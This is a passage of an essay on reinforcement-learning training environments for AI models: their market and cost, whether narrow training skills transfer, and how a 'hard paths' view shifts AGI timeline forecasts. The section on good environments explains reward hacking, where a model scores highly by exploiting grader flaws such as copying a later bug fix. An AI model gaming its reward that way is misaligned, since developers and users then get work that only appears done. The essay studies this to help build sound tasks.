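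Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate how much computing power goes into training on one task. They assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at a public price of $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 500{,}000 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480.$$

If a company uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Spending only $100 on the task would then be a false economy, because a bad task wastes far more money than it saves. The three authors work at Mechanize, which sells environments, so they have a financial interest in this conclusion. Their token count was also a forecast, and it was five times the average they saw at the time.

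In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), published by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that one training run on a hard programming task costs $10 to $1,000.

| Item | Reported or estimated cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
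| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Computing power for one task over five runs | About $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. Erdil and colleagues expected companies to pay a few thousand dollars for a typical task by about August 2026. The argument for paying more depends only on the cost of computing power, so if prices rise that far, the increase won't be good evidence that paths are hard.

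Spending on environments is still fairly small. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026. These are different companies, but environments clearly take a minor share. If managers thought that environments were the main constraint and that more money would help, they would presumably give them more of the budget. Either environments are less of a constraint than suppliers claim, or money doesn't easily buy good ones. One founder told Barber and Denain that the difficulty of producing enough good tasks limited the firm's revenue.

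### What makes a good environment

The people Barber and Denain interviewed worry most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the project's later history and copy the repair. Hard tasks are especially vulnerable to this. Suppose that a model tries the honest route in 99% of its attempts and succeeds in 2% of those, while in the other 1% it uses a trick that always works. Then the trick's share of all the rewarded attempts is

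$$\frac{0.01}{0.99\times 0.02 + 0.01} \approx 34\%.$$

If a model can get rewards by exploiting a flaw in the grader, training will strengthen that trick much faster than it strengthens solving the task as intended, because every attempt at the trick gets a reward. Shah described this situation in 2020, in which a narrow solution lowers the loss sooner than the beginnings of a general one. A developer who finds the flaw can fix it, but one founder said this takes many rounds of checking.

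Buyers also want tasks of the right difficulty. Several people mentioned a minimum success rate of around 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, a model has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, and about 92% in 128, so most such tasks won't give every attempt a reward of zero. One person suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, and dropping a task once its rate reaches around 70%. The tasks at 0% may become learnable as the model improves. A researcher said the tasks should also draw on common skills.

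The industry has learned by experience much of what the experiments with parities and star graphs show. It knows that a dataset needs easier tasks related to its hard ones and must not allow shortcuts. In Ngo's terms, people now have a decent idea of how to make a chosen skill learnable. They say their main practical difficulty is managing the contractors who write the tasks and making sure those contractors don't use a language model to write them.

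That is a problem of manufacturing. It would exist even if every well-made environment led straight to general ability.

### Patel's dilemma

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (a different Patel from Kourabi's co-author) thinks the purchases are a reason to doubt that AGI is close. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he argues that people don't need to rehearse every piece of software they might ever use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in training them in one skill after another beforehand, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

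Dwarkesh Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and will have a different small problem next week, so it is impractical to build a custom training programme for each one.

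Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, gave a possible explanation a month earlier in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. According to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, he suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, and that companies may design environments that prepare models for tests. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at that, but at little else.

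If the test-like environments are to blame, the explanation is almost exactly the hard paths hypothesis. The environments that companies think of first would produce narrow skill, and companies would need to find better ones. But if the defect is in how neural networks learn, better environments may not help much, and fixing it would require the kind of insight that other sceptics think is missing. Sutskever's remarks support both readings, though his word "fundamental" suggests the second.

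Dwarkesh Patel considers two replies to the dilemma. The first is that building a skill in once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it again. Let $F$ be the cost of building it in, $c$ the cost of learning it on the job, and $n$ the number of workplaces that need it. Building it in is cheaper when

$$F < nc.$$

If training environments for using a web browser cost $10 million and learning on the job would cost $100 per workplace, building the environments is cheaper once a model is used in more than 100,000 workplaces. A popular model would easily exceed that. An environment for one laboratory's slides would serve only one workplace, so building it would almost never save money. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this argument for browsers and other common tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on things specific to one employer.

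The reply shows that the first half of the dilemma is too strong. Building specific skills into models can make sense even if they will soon learn on the job, if only because a company needs revenue until then. Suppose a company that expects human-like learners within three years would buy environments with 90% probability, and one that expects them much later would certainly do so. A purchase would then favour the later date by a likelihood ratio of only ten to nine.

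Dwarkesh Patel argues that a company expecting to automate AI research soon would have no reason to buy training in making a consultant's slides, because an AI researcher doesn't need that skill. But the same company sells its models to consultants, which gives it a reason to teach the skill anyway. Kourabi and Patel report that coding environments are in the highest demand, and that Google DeepMind has been particularly interested in environments for machine learning. These purchases fit a company that wants to automate its own research and pay for it by selling office software.

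The second reply is that skill in AI research might be enough. Companies could train an automated researcher on narrow tasks, run millions of copies, and have them discover how to learn from experience. Dwarkesh Patel finds this very implausible because the researcher would lack a child's ability to learn and would have to solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century.

His objection was stronger in December 2025 than it is now. GPT-5.6 Sol has since settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, apparently without learning as a child does. So a system can find what experts have missed without human-like learning. But while a mathematician can check a proof without building anything, a company checking a new learning algorithm has to train a model with it and see what the model can do. A method that works only at large scale may look useless in a small test.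 An automated researcher would also have to answer Ngo's question of what to train on, though it could try far more answers than people can.

The second half of the dilemma depends on what AGI means. Dwarkesh Patel defines it as a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work jobs, which probably requires learning on the job. Transformative AI might not require it, if companies can automate enough of the economy by adding skills one at a time.

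Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 10,000 training tasks at $1,000 per task. The tasks would cost $10 billion, and the computing power would cost another $24 billion at Erdil and colleagues' figure of $2,400 per task. Large AI companies could afford that over a few years. But if each of a million workplaces also needed 100 tasks of its own, the cost would rise by $340 billion, and much of the work would need repeating whenever the workplaces changed. The inputs are invented, but they suggest that AI companies could afford to build tasks for standard skills but not for local ones. As Dwarkesh Patel says, local skills such as the biologist's identification of macrophages are the harder case for these companies.

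### Do the skills carry over?

Both figures are based on the assumption that training on one task does not help with any other. Any transfer between skills would reduce the amount of training needed, and enough transfer would remove the dilemma, because a model trained on a wide enough range of skills would need little or no further training to learn the next one.

The available evidence is mixed. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities, and another person thought demand for them might be shrinking. Kourabi and Patel attribute advertised improvements at making slides and spreadsheets directly to additional reinforcement learning, which suggests training improves one skill at a time. But they also report that OpenAI feeds pooled data from all its programmes back into an earlier stage of training, and that this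 improves performance in all areas. They give no measurements for either claim.

Shao and colleagues' results with random rewards suggest that SPIRAL's transfer from poker to mathematics may only have drawn on abilities the model already had. Claude Fable 5.2's success with a simulated robot is a bigger jump. Dwarkesh Patel had used robotics as an example of a field where models need to practise everything, but outsiders can't check what Fable practised in training.

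Broad tests of office work don't settle the question either. OpenAI's GDPval has more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including filing a tax return for an invented person and making slides for a resort. Experts, rather than an automatic grader, compare a model's work with a human professional's. By January 2026, they judged GPT-5.2's work to be at least as good about 71% of the time. But AI companies hire the same kinds of experts to write training tasks, so a high score could mean either that the model transferred its skills to the 44 occupations or that it had practised for most of them.

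A company could find out by leaving something out. It would train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on all its environments and one on all except those for spreadsheets, and test both on new spreadsheet tasks. The share of the improvement that survives is

$$\tau = \frac{s_{\text{without}} - s_0}{s_{\text{with}} - s_0},$$

where $s_0$ is the score before this training. If the score starts at 20% and rises to 70% with spreadsheet environments and 45% without them, $\tau$ is 0.5. Half of the improvement came from practising other things.

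The trend in $\tau$ would be more informative than its value. If $\tau$ rises towards 1 as a company adds other kinds of environment, each new skill needs less preparation than the last, and training on narrow tasks is becoming a path to general ability. If it stays at 0.2 from the tenth kind of environment to the thousandth, the company is only adding skills one at a time. A low value could still rise later, because a general strategy may take over only once there are enough tasks, as it did in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments.

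Learning without changing parameters is a more direct test of what Dwarkesh Patel thought was missing. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games this way, which makes Sutskever's "dramatically worse" look out of date for short tasks in closed worlds. That doesn't show that a model can improve much over six months in a laboratory. Patel expected learning on the job to improve gradually, as learning from examples in a prompt had done since GPT-3, and thought it might take another five to ten years to reach human level. Astra's result seems consistent with gradual improvement, though perhaps faster than he expected.

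### How far more computing power goes

If environments teach skills that carry over, companies might get more from them by training longer. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks this will soon become impractical. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare giving a reasoning model more reinforcement learning with letting it think for longer when it answers. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning typically improves results half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking, so an improvement that takes 100 times as much thinking takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

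Companies could afford such increases at first because they were spending very little on reinforcement learning. Suppose a training budget has 99 units for text prediction and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by 100 roughly doubles the total, to 199 units. Multiplying it by 100 again brings the total to 10,099, about 50 times as much. If Ord's trend continues, the second increase improves the model as much as the first did.

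Ord also estimates that an improvement like that between GPT generations would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, a figure Dwarkesh Patel quotes. The estimate combines his ratio with others' finding that a 100-fold increase in ordinary training helps about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many powers of ten as thinking for the same gain, 1,000 becomes 1,000,000. This estimate is much less reliable than Ord's ratio alone because it combines two rough ratios from different models.

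A more basic criticism is that Ord extrapolates from one company's methods over a short period. AI companies have a strong incentive to find more efficient methods, and they can change the tasks they train on. A better set of environments could produce the same improvement with much less computing power, which is why companies pay for them.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) provides some support for this criticism, along with a new reason for pessimism. It fits the improvement from a training run to an S-shaped curve,

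$$R_C - R_0 = \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, $R_C$ is the pass rate after computing power $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing power that gets the model halfway from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. At $C_{\text{mid}}$, training longer still helps a lot, because half of the possible gain is left. With $B = 1$, ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ achieves 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99%. The study fitted curves to runs of a few thousand GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) and checked their predictions in runs of up to 100,000.

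On a logarithmic scale, the middle of such a curve is nearly straight. If Ord's data come from the middle, extending his line will overestimate what the same recipe can eventually achieve. But the study also chose among training methods by looking for the highest ceiling, $A$, so the ceiling depends on the recipe. The important question for Ngo's hypothesis is whether better environments also raise the ceiling, and we can't answer it from a curve fitted to one pass rate.

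Expensive training alone is not evidence of a hard path. A model that gets one score after half a million tokens learns little from each attempt, even if the attempts lead steadily towards general ability. However, high costs make the distinction between expensive training and a hard path less important in practice, because a company that can afford to train on only a limited number of tasks has to choose the right ones.

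### Environments built by models

Environments would stop being scarce if models could make them. Models already do much of the work of making programming environments. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a pipeline that starts with 450,000 proposed changes to software from about 30,000 public projects and discards any that are too small, poorly described or without tests. A language model then reads each project's files and writes instructions for installing it. Finally, the pipeline runs the tests and keeps a task only if at least one test failed before the human programmer's change, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. It keeps 21,336 of the original 450,000, or just under 5%.

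Another pipeline, SWE-smith, gets more tasks out of each project by inserting new bugs into working code. Sometimes a model writes a subtle error, and sometimes a fixed rule removes a loop or swaps two branches of the program. The pipeline keeps each bug that breaks at least one existing test. These methods have reached production, or something close to it. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the main website for sharing software.

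The checks guarantee that each task has a solution the grader accepts, but not that the grader rejects bad solutions. A program can pass every test and still be badly designed. Erdil and colleagues also point out that procedurally generated tasks are less varied. A model may learn less from a thousand bugs inserted into one project than from a hundred that programmers made in different ones.

Programming also has an unusually large supply of material for building environments. People had already written the software, tests and corrections and left them in public with a full history, so the model only had to turn them into tasks. There is no equivalent archive of research projects or business decisions in which each mistake comes with an automatic test that detects it. When models build environments from scratch, the results are often worse. A researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone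 uses AI to copy websites, and that the copies are so buggy that many of the available environments are useless.

Greenblatt wrote in September 2025 that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. He guessed that human engineers take a few days to build a new class of environment, and that a model would need at least 80% reliability on day-long tasks to do the same. He thought this might be about three years away, and expected help from models to increase gradually before then. The programming part of that guess now seems cautious, since Fable 5.2 and its helpers produced an operating system in eight days and a working copy of a spreadsheet program should be easier.

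Judging an environment may be harder than programming it. A model can test whether a task has a solution by solving it, and can look for shortcuts by trying to cheat. But finding out whether practice on the task improves performance on other tasks requires training a model on it and testing the result. That is expensive with a large model, and results from small models may not apply to large ones. An automated process would therefore be good at producing more of the kinds of task that already work, but would have much less to guide it towards kinds that nobody has tried.

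In 2020, one reader of Ngo's post asked people not to publicise ideas about which features lead to general intelligence, arguing that this would speed up AI more than it would help make it safe. Ngo preferred open discussion in most cases, but said he would keep quiet about a trick that made random environments much easier to generate. Researchers now publish automatic pipelines for generating coding tasks, which are a modest version of that trick.

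### A hard path or ordinary engineering?

The number of suppliers, the total spending and the price of a task are poor evidence for either side, because all three would have risen even in a world of easy paths, as long as customers pay for models that can use Excel. The number of tasks needed to teach each new skill would be much better evidence. If a company needed 10,000 tasks to teach its models bookkeeping, 5,000 for insurance claims and 500 for managing a warehouse, the training would be producing general ability. If every new field took another 10,000, the training would be producing only narrow skills, though the business would still be profitable. AI companies must know roughly which of these is happening, but they don't publish the figures.

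Companies reuse their environments, so they can run another test by training an old base model and a new one on identical tasks. If the new model's skills generalize much further, the environments were not what limited the old one. If both models fail to generalize in the same places, the tasks are a more likely cause, although a weakness common to both architectures could have the same effect.

The clearest sign of a hard path would be repeated failure to train an ability despite good engineering. For example, companies might build thousands of well-tested environments for the ability, with easier versions leading up to it, and models might still keep finding ways to score well without acquiring it. If a missing skill appears after someone fixes the grader or adds easier tasks, it needed only ordinary engineering. This has usually happened so far in programming and office software, which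 is evidence for easy paths to those skills.

The market might find a path to general ability by training models on long projects. Barber and Denain report growing interest in longer tasks, but one founder's example is a job that spans several browser tabs. Erdil and colleagues imagine more ambitious tasks, such as running a mock online shop or repairing a large software system under heavy use. If a model that has run many mock shops can also manage a research project, the market will have found that path without anyone having to understand general intelligence. If the model can only run shops, companies will have to find out what else a research project requires, and hiring more contractors may not help.

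## How the hypothesis changes AI timelines

Ngo and Shah both saw the hard paths hypothesis as a reason to expect AGI later, but neither estimated how many years later. GPT-3 then shortened Shah's timeline (his probability distribution over the date of AGI).

To turn this view into dates, a forecaster has to estimate when someone will find a suitable training environment, as well as when computing power and algorithms will be good enough. Let $C$ and $A$ be the dates when computing power and algorithms become sufficient, and $E$ the date when someone has the right environment. If people work on all three at once, AGI arrives at

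$$T = \max(C, A, E),$$

so the environment delays AGI only if it comes last.

Suppose that computing power and algorithms will be ready in ten years, and that finding the environment takes five years on average, with the same chance of success each year. If researchers start searching today, they have an 86% chance of finding the environment in time, and the expected delay is about eight months. But if they can't recognise a good environment until they have the models to try it on, the expected delay is the full five years. That is a real possibility, because results from small models may not apply to large ones.

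### Biological anchors and yearly trials

Two well-known forecasting models from the time of Ngo's post contain little about this search. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated a draft report on "biological anchors" in 2020. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, she treated computing power as the key bottleneck. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative model.

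Environments affect Cotra's estimates mainly through the length of their tasks. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while a model that runs a company may wait months for it, so learning from the same number of examples takes far more computing power. In Cotra, Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI Timelines*, a written debate from 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo describes her middle case as needing 10,000 to a million seconds of experience per example. In her forecast, a difficult environment therefore increases the computing power required, but someone can eventually supply it. If the hard paths hypothesis is true, some environments won't lead to general ability with any amount of computing power that someone could obtain.

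Cotra's evolution anchor is the most relevant one here. According to *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors*, it estimates the computation done by all animals from the first with neurons to modern humans. Some people use it as an upper bound on the computation needed to reach general ability, since repeating evolution ought to be enough.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the estimate counts only neurons. Animals also need an environment, and simulating a rich one could take many orders of magnitude more computing power. Cotra thought that running the model would probably take more computing power than running its environment, though Sempere points out that her wording was not very confident. One reply is that the environment could be a set of fairly simple games played for a very long time. Cotra also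 expected designers to improve on nature by using smaller populations and a less noisy measure of fitness.

The observation selection effect is a separate problem for the upper bound. If a planet like ours had only a one in a thousand chance of producing general intelligence, a developer would have to repeat evolution a thousand times on average, and the anchor would be a thousand times too low. Cotra gave a 10% chance that all her anchors were much too low, but a strong believer in hard paths would want to give that a higher probability.

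Tom Davidson's approach requires almost no knowledge of how AI works. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treats the history of AI as a series of trials that have all failed so far. Suppose that the field had a 1 in 300 chance of producing AGI in its first year, 1956. A simple version of his rule then gives a chance of

$$\frac{1}{300+n}$$

for the next year after $n$ failures. After 65 failed years, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also tried counting trials by researcher-years and by computing power. His central estimate for 2036 was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

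In this model, a year spent on the wrong environments counts as another failed trial, and each failure makes success in the next year less likely. But if the path has several stages, success in the first year is almost impossible because every stage is still ahead, and the chance rises as researchers complete them. Davidson considers an extension closer to this, in which AGI requires several separate achievements.

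### Four stages, six forecasts

Suppose that AGI requires $n$ stages, and that each takes $m$ years on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment. If researchers can start each stage only after finishing the one before, the probability of passing all of them within $t$ years is

$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-t/m}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{(t/m)^j}{j!}.$$

The table gives the chance of success within five years when each stage takes two years on average, except where stated.

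| Assumption | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|
| One stage | 92% |
| Four stages in sequence | 24% |
| Four stages in parallel | 71% |
| Four in sequence, all fast (1 year each) or all slow (3 years each), with equal probability | 41% |
| Four in sequence, but one advance clears three of them | 71% |
| Four in sequence, but each wait is half as long as the last | 77% |

Someone who agrees that each stage is easy can therefore still doubt that AGI will arrive within five years. But the 24% depends on the stages being independent and happening strictly one after another, and both assumptions are questionable. Some developers can build environments for long projects while others work on learning from experience. The stages may also be correlated, because progress on each depends on the same researchers, computing power and methods.

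Correlation between the stages makes both early and late arrival more likely. In the fourth row, the chance of arrival within five years is 41%, compared with 31% if each stage separately has an equal chance of being fast or slow. The chance within 15 years is 87%, compared with 94% if every stage were known to take two years on average. A forecaster who is unsure whether the whole path is hard should therefore use a wide distribution rather than just move every date later.

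A single advance could also plausibly clear several stages. Training models to predict text taught them translation, question answering and some arithmetic at the same time, although people had worked on these as separate problems. If there is a 30% chance that one advance clears all four stages, the chance of success within five years rises from 24% to about 45%.

The last row is about AI systems that speed up research. In Tsvi and Abram's *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a participant compares AI's obstacles to whack-a-mole, because each time someone names a weakness and someone else suggests a fix, another weakness appears. Anyone who expects AGI soon should therefore expect obstacles that nobody has named yet. Abram replies that researchers can try again whenever they fail, and that AI may become good enough to help clear the remaining obstacles. Tsvi doubts this will happen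 soon, because he thinks a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas and people have found few of them.

Another mistake is to estimate the length of a sequence by adding up the median waits for its stages. The median wait for one of the stages, which average two years each, is about 1.4 years. Four of these medians add up to 5.5 years, but the median for the whole sequence is 7.3 years because an occasional very long wait pulls up the total. Ryan Greenblatt points this out about his own forecasts in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). His median dates for two milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but his median estimate of the time between them is only about 1.75 years.

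### The danger of multiplying steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the argument from many steps much further. They listed ten things that must happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied:

$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.4\%.$$

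Much of the list has nothing to do with training. Transformative AGI here means AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The list therefore requires cheap robots, a huge expansion of chip production, and no derailment by war, regulation or a pandemic. The lowest probability, 16%, is for running AGI at under $25 an hour per human equivalent.

The first two steps are closest to the hard paths hypothesis. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give a 60% chance that people invent the necessary algorithms and a 40% chance that people then find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do, so the chance of both is 24%. The second step is partly about environments, because the pair think many skills require long sequences of real feedback. A critic objected that developers can run thousands of copies in parallel. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that this works for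 Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, whereas companies developing self-driving cars have to collect expensive experience on real roads.

The main dispute is about the multiplication. Imagine that there are two equally likely worlds. In the easy one, each of ten steps succeeds with probability 95%, and in the hard one, each succeeds with probability 50%. The average for a single step is 72.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 4%. But the true chance that all ten succeed is

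$$\tfrac12\,(0.95^{10} + 0.5^{10}) \approx 30\%.$$

Each success is evidence that we live in the easy world. A forecaster who has seen nine successes should give the tenth step a 95% chance of success. Using 72.5% for every step makes the estimated chance that all ten succeed more than seven times too low.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders know about this danger and say they avoided it. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI builds chip factories much faster than today's. They also think some risks are higher in that world, since governments might panic. So the disagreement is about whether they adjusted their figures enough. This is hard to check, because people rarely have good intuitions about how likely a tenth event is given that nine others have happened.

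The critic also argued that success in one area can make up for failure in another. If five independent quantities follow bell curves, each has an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is only 1 in 32, but their sum still has an even chance of being above its own average. Similarly, an algorithm that needs less computation could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that their conditional probabilities already allow for this.

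The same objection applies to a list of hard stages for training. More computing power can get a model through a long plateau, and a good curriculum can reduce the computing power it needs. A forecaster who requires every ingredient to be good enough on its own will predict too late a date for AGI. However, computing power can't replace a missing training signal.

### Could a delay end in a jump?

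If the environment is the last missing piece, computing power will keep growing while people look for it. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, estimates that available computing power triples each year. At that rate, if people found the environment five years after there was enough computing power to use it, they would have 243 times as much as they needed. Computing power would reach the 10,000-fold increase in Ngo's thought experiment in a little over eight years.

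A developer who found the right training environment could train a much larger model than necessary, or run an enormous number of copies. The hard paths hypothesis could therefore imply that general AI would arrive later but more suddenly, though Ngo doesn't draw this inference in his post.

A sudden jump also depends on conditions that may not hold. Training environments that are nearly right must produce little general ability, or progress will be gradual as people improve them. The right environment must also be fairly easy to build, because a developer who still needs a million expert-written tasks can't use all the stockpiled computing power at once. The stockpile may also stop growing so fast. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be taking a huge share of the world's chips and memory by 2030, after which it can't keep expanding by taking them from other uses.

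Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, sees this as a reason to expect slower progress after 2030 if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If the hard paths hypothesis is right, this would also make a sudden jump less dramatic.

### Are better environments already part of the trend?

In 2025, some people expected a jump of this kind very soon. They argued that companies had scaled up reinforcement learning with poor environments, so good ones would bring a surge. Greenblatt disagreed in an essay for Redwood Research. He thought better environments had already caused a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend included their effect.

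Suppose AI improves by 15 points a year on some scale, and 5 of those points come from better environments. If environments keep improving at the same pace, the total stays at 15, and adding another 5 points for better environments would count them twice. A surge would require environments to improve faster than before, with the extra effort taken from less useful work. Greenblatt thinks companies mostly move effort between options of similar value.

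The argument also applies to predictions of a slowdown. Companies were already struggling to get enough good tasks when they made the progress behind the existing trend, so the struggle alone is no reason to expect less progress. Progress would slow if they instead ran out of improvements to make.

Greenblatt expects companies to buy much better environments. He estimates that OpenAI might spend around $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic around $6 billion, and he thinks it would be reasonable to spend a twentieth of such budgets on environments. A billion dollars would buy a million environments at $1,000 each. He also thinks it is reasonable to spend about as much on a task as on the computing power to train on it. For comparison, he says even making training four times as efficient would bring only about half a year of progress.

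He allows several exceptions. Companies might have gained very little from good environments so far, though he saw no strong public evidence for this. The trend might level off or accelerate, or there might be a massive breakthrough. He counts perhaps two in the past 20 years, deep learning at scale and the scaling up of generative pretraining. That suggests one per decade, though he would also accept one every seven or every 20 years. The chance of at least one within three years is 26% at one per decade, 35% at one every seven years and 14% at one every 20 years.

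His second example, generative pretraining, favours Ngo's view. Generative pretraining means training a model to predict text, so one of the two breakthroughs was largely a discovery about what to train on. This shows that finding the right environment can break a trend, even if ordinary improvements to environments don't.

The argument covers only the skills that a trend measures. Programming environments have been improving for years, so the trend in programming ability can already include their effect. But if nobody has a useful environment for running a research programme, there is no trend in that ability to extrapolate. This may be why Greenblatt, whose argument is about the pace of measured progress, can expect it to stay steady while a writer quoted in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* moved slightly towards longer timelines. The writer questioned whether that progress is general,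 taking companies' need for so many handmade environments as a sign that models still lack the core of learning that AGI requires.

### What time horizons measure

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds a model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

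Wiblin reports that the horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and about every four months after that. The faster pace roughly coincides with the growth of reinforcement learning. Greenblatt grants that this growth probably pushed progress somewhat above trend in 2025, though he doesn't consider it a massive break. The record therefore fits his claim only loosely, since one push on training tasks seems to have raised the pace. The record also doesn't show how much of the effect came from better environments and how much from more computing power.

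It is also unclear whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* considers a scenario in which the speedup came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which probably couldn't continue for much more than another year. Horizons would then go back to doubling every seven months. Even so, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would have left them about ten times as long as the seven-month trend would have.

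The measurements also depend on the tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, some older models' horizons fell and some newer models' rose, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. If a model starts with a horizon of about five hours and the trend continues, the shorter doubling time alone means that models reach a working month of 167 hours nearly six months earlier.

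Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, including the much shorter horizon for 80% reliability.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between these two models, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by about 40%. The intervals are too wide for either change to be precise. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models had reached the top of METR's scale because METR had too few tasks long enough for the models to fail. The last update logged on METR's page was from May.

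The horizon also measures a narrow kind of work. The tasks are cleanly specified, and the people timed on them are new to the code. In some cases, someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time. Wiblin adds METR's rule of thumb that a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its 50% horizon, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

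Greenblatt's 2026 essay gives a better idea of how much the results depend on the type of task. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, he estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long. In two large software projects, his automated set-up did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work. But he thinks the horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies is a third to a half as long as on METR's.

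This is roughly what someone who believes in hard paths would expect, since models do best where companies can make good environments most cheaply. Greenblatt also thinks that models have poor judgement in many areas, that their judgement is improving much more slowly, and that training it in one area doesn't yet help much in others.

Another explanation is that a model can check its own work during an easily checked task and keep fixing mistakes until the tests pass. A reply to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* adds that many of the longest tasks are easy to split up and delegate. Both advantages would exist even if training had produced equal skill at everything. Separating them from the effect of training would require comparing tasks that are equally easy to check and divide but differ in how much models have practised them.

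### What current forecasts assume

Wiblin thinks one of the biggest open questions in forecasting is how much reinforcement learning on checkable tasks improves everything else. He says AI companies may know the answer but haven't published it. Forecasters therefore have to assume an answer, and they also predict different milestones.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Median mid-2028 |
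| Cotra, 2026 | A company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | Median early 2030 |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | Nearly the same as Cotra's | Median early 2031 |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028, with a real chance of the mid-2030s |
| Dwarkesh Patel, December 2025 | Learning on the job as well as people do | Perhaps 2030 to 2035 |
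| Ege Erdil, 2023 | AI can do 99% of remote jobs | Median about 2063 |

Kokotajlo's date is the earliest, but his milestone requires the least generality. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his date earlier, from late 2029. A later update from the group describes a simple calculation behind such dates. Kokotajlo guesses that AI makes programmers at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires a 20-fold speedup. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

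This calculation has no term for the search for a new environment. The project's full model assumes data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, thinks modelling data separately would probably lengthen timelines a bit. His colleague Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of reaching the milestone by January 2030 to 60%, mostly because of factors the model leaves out. These adjustments are fairly small, which makes sense for a milestone in programming, where good environments are plentiful.

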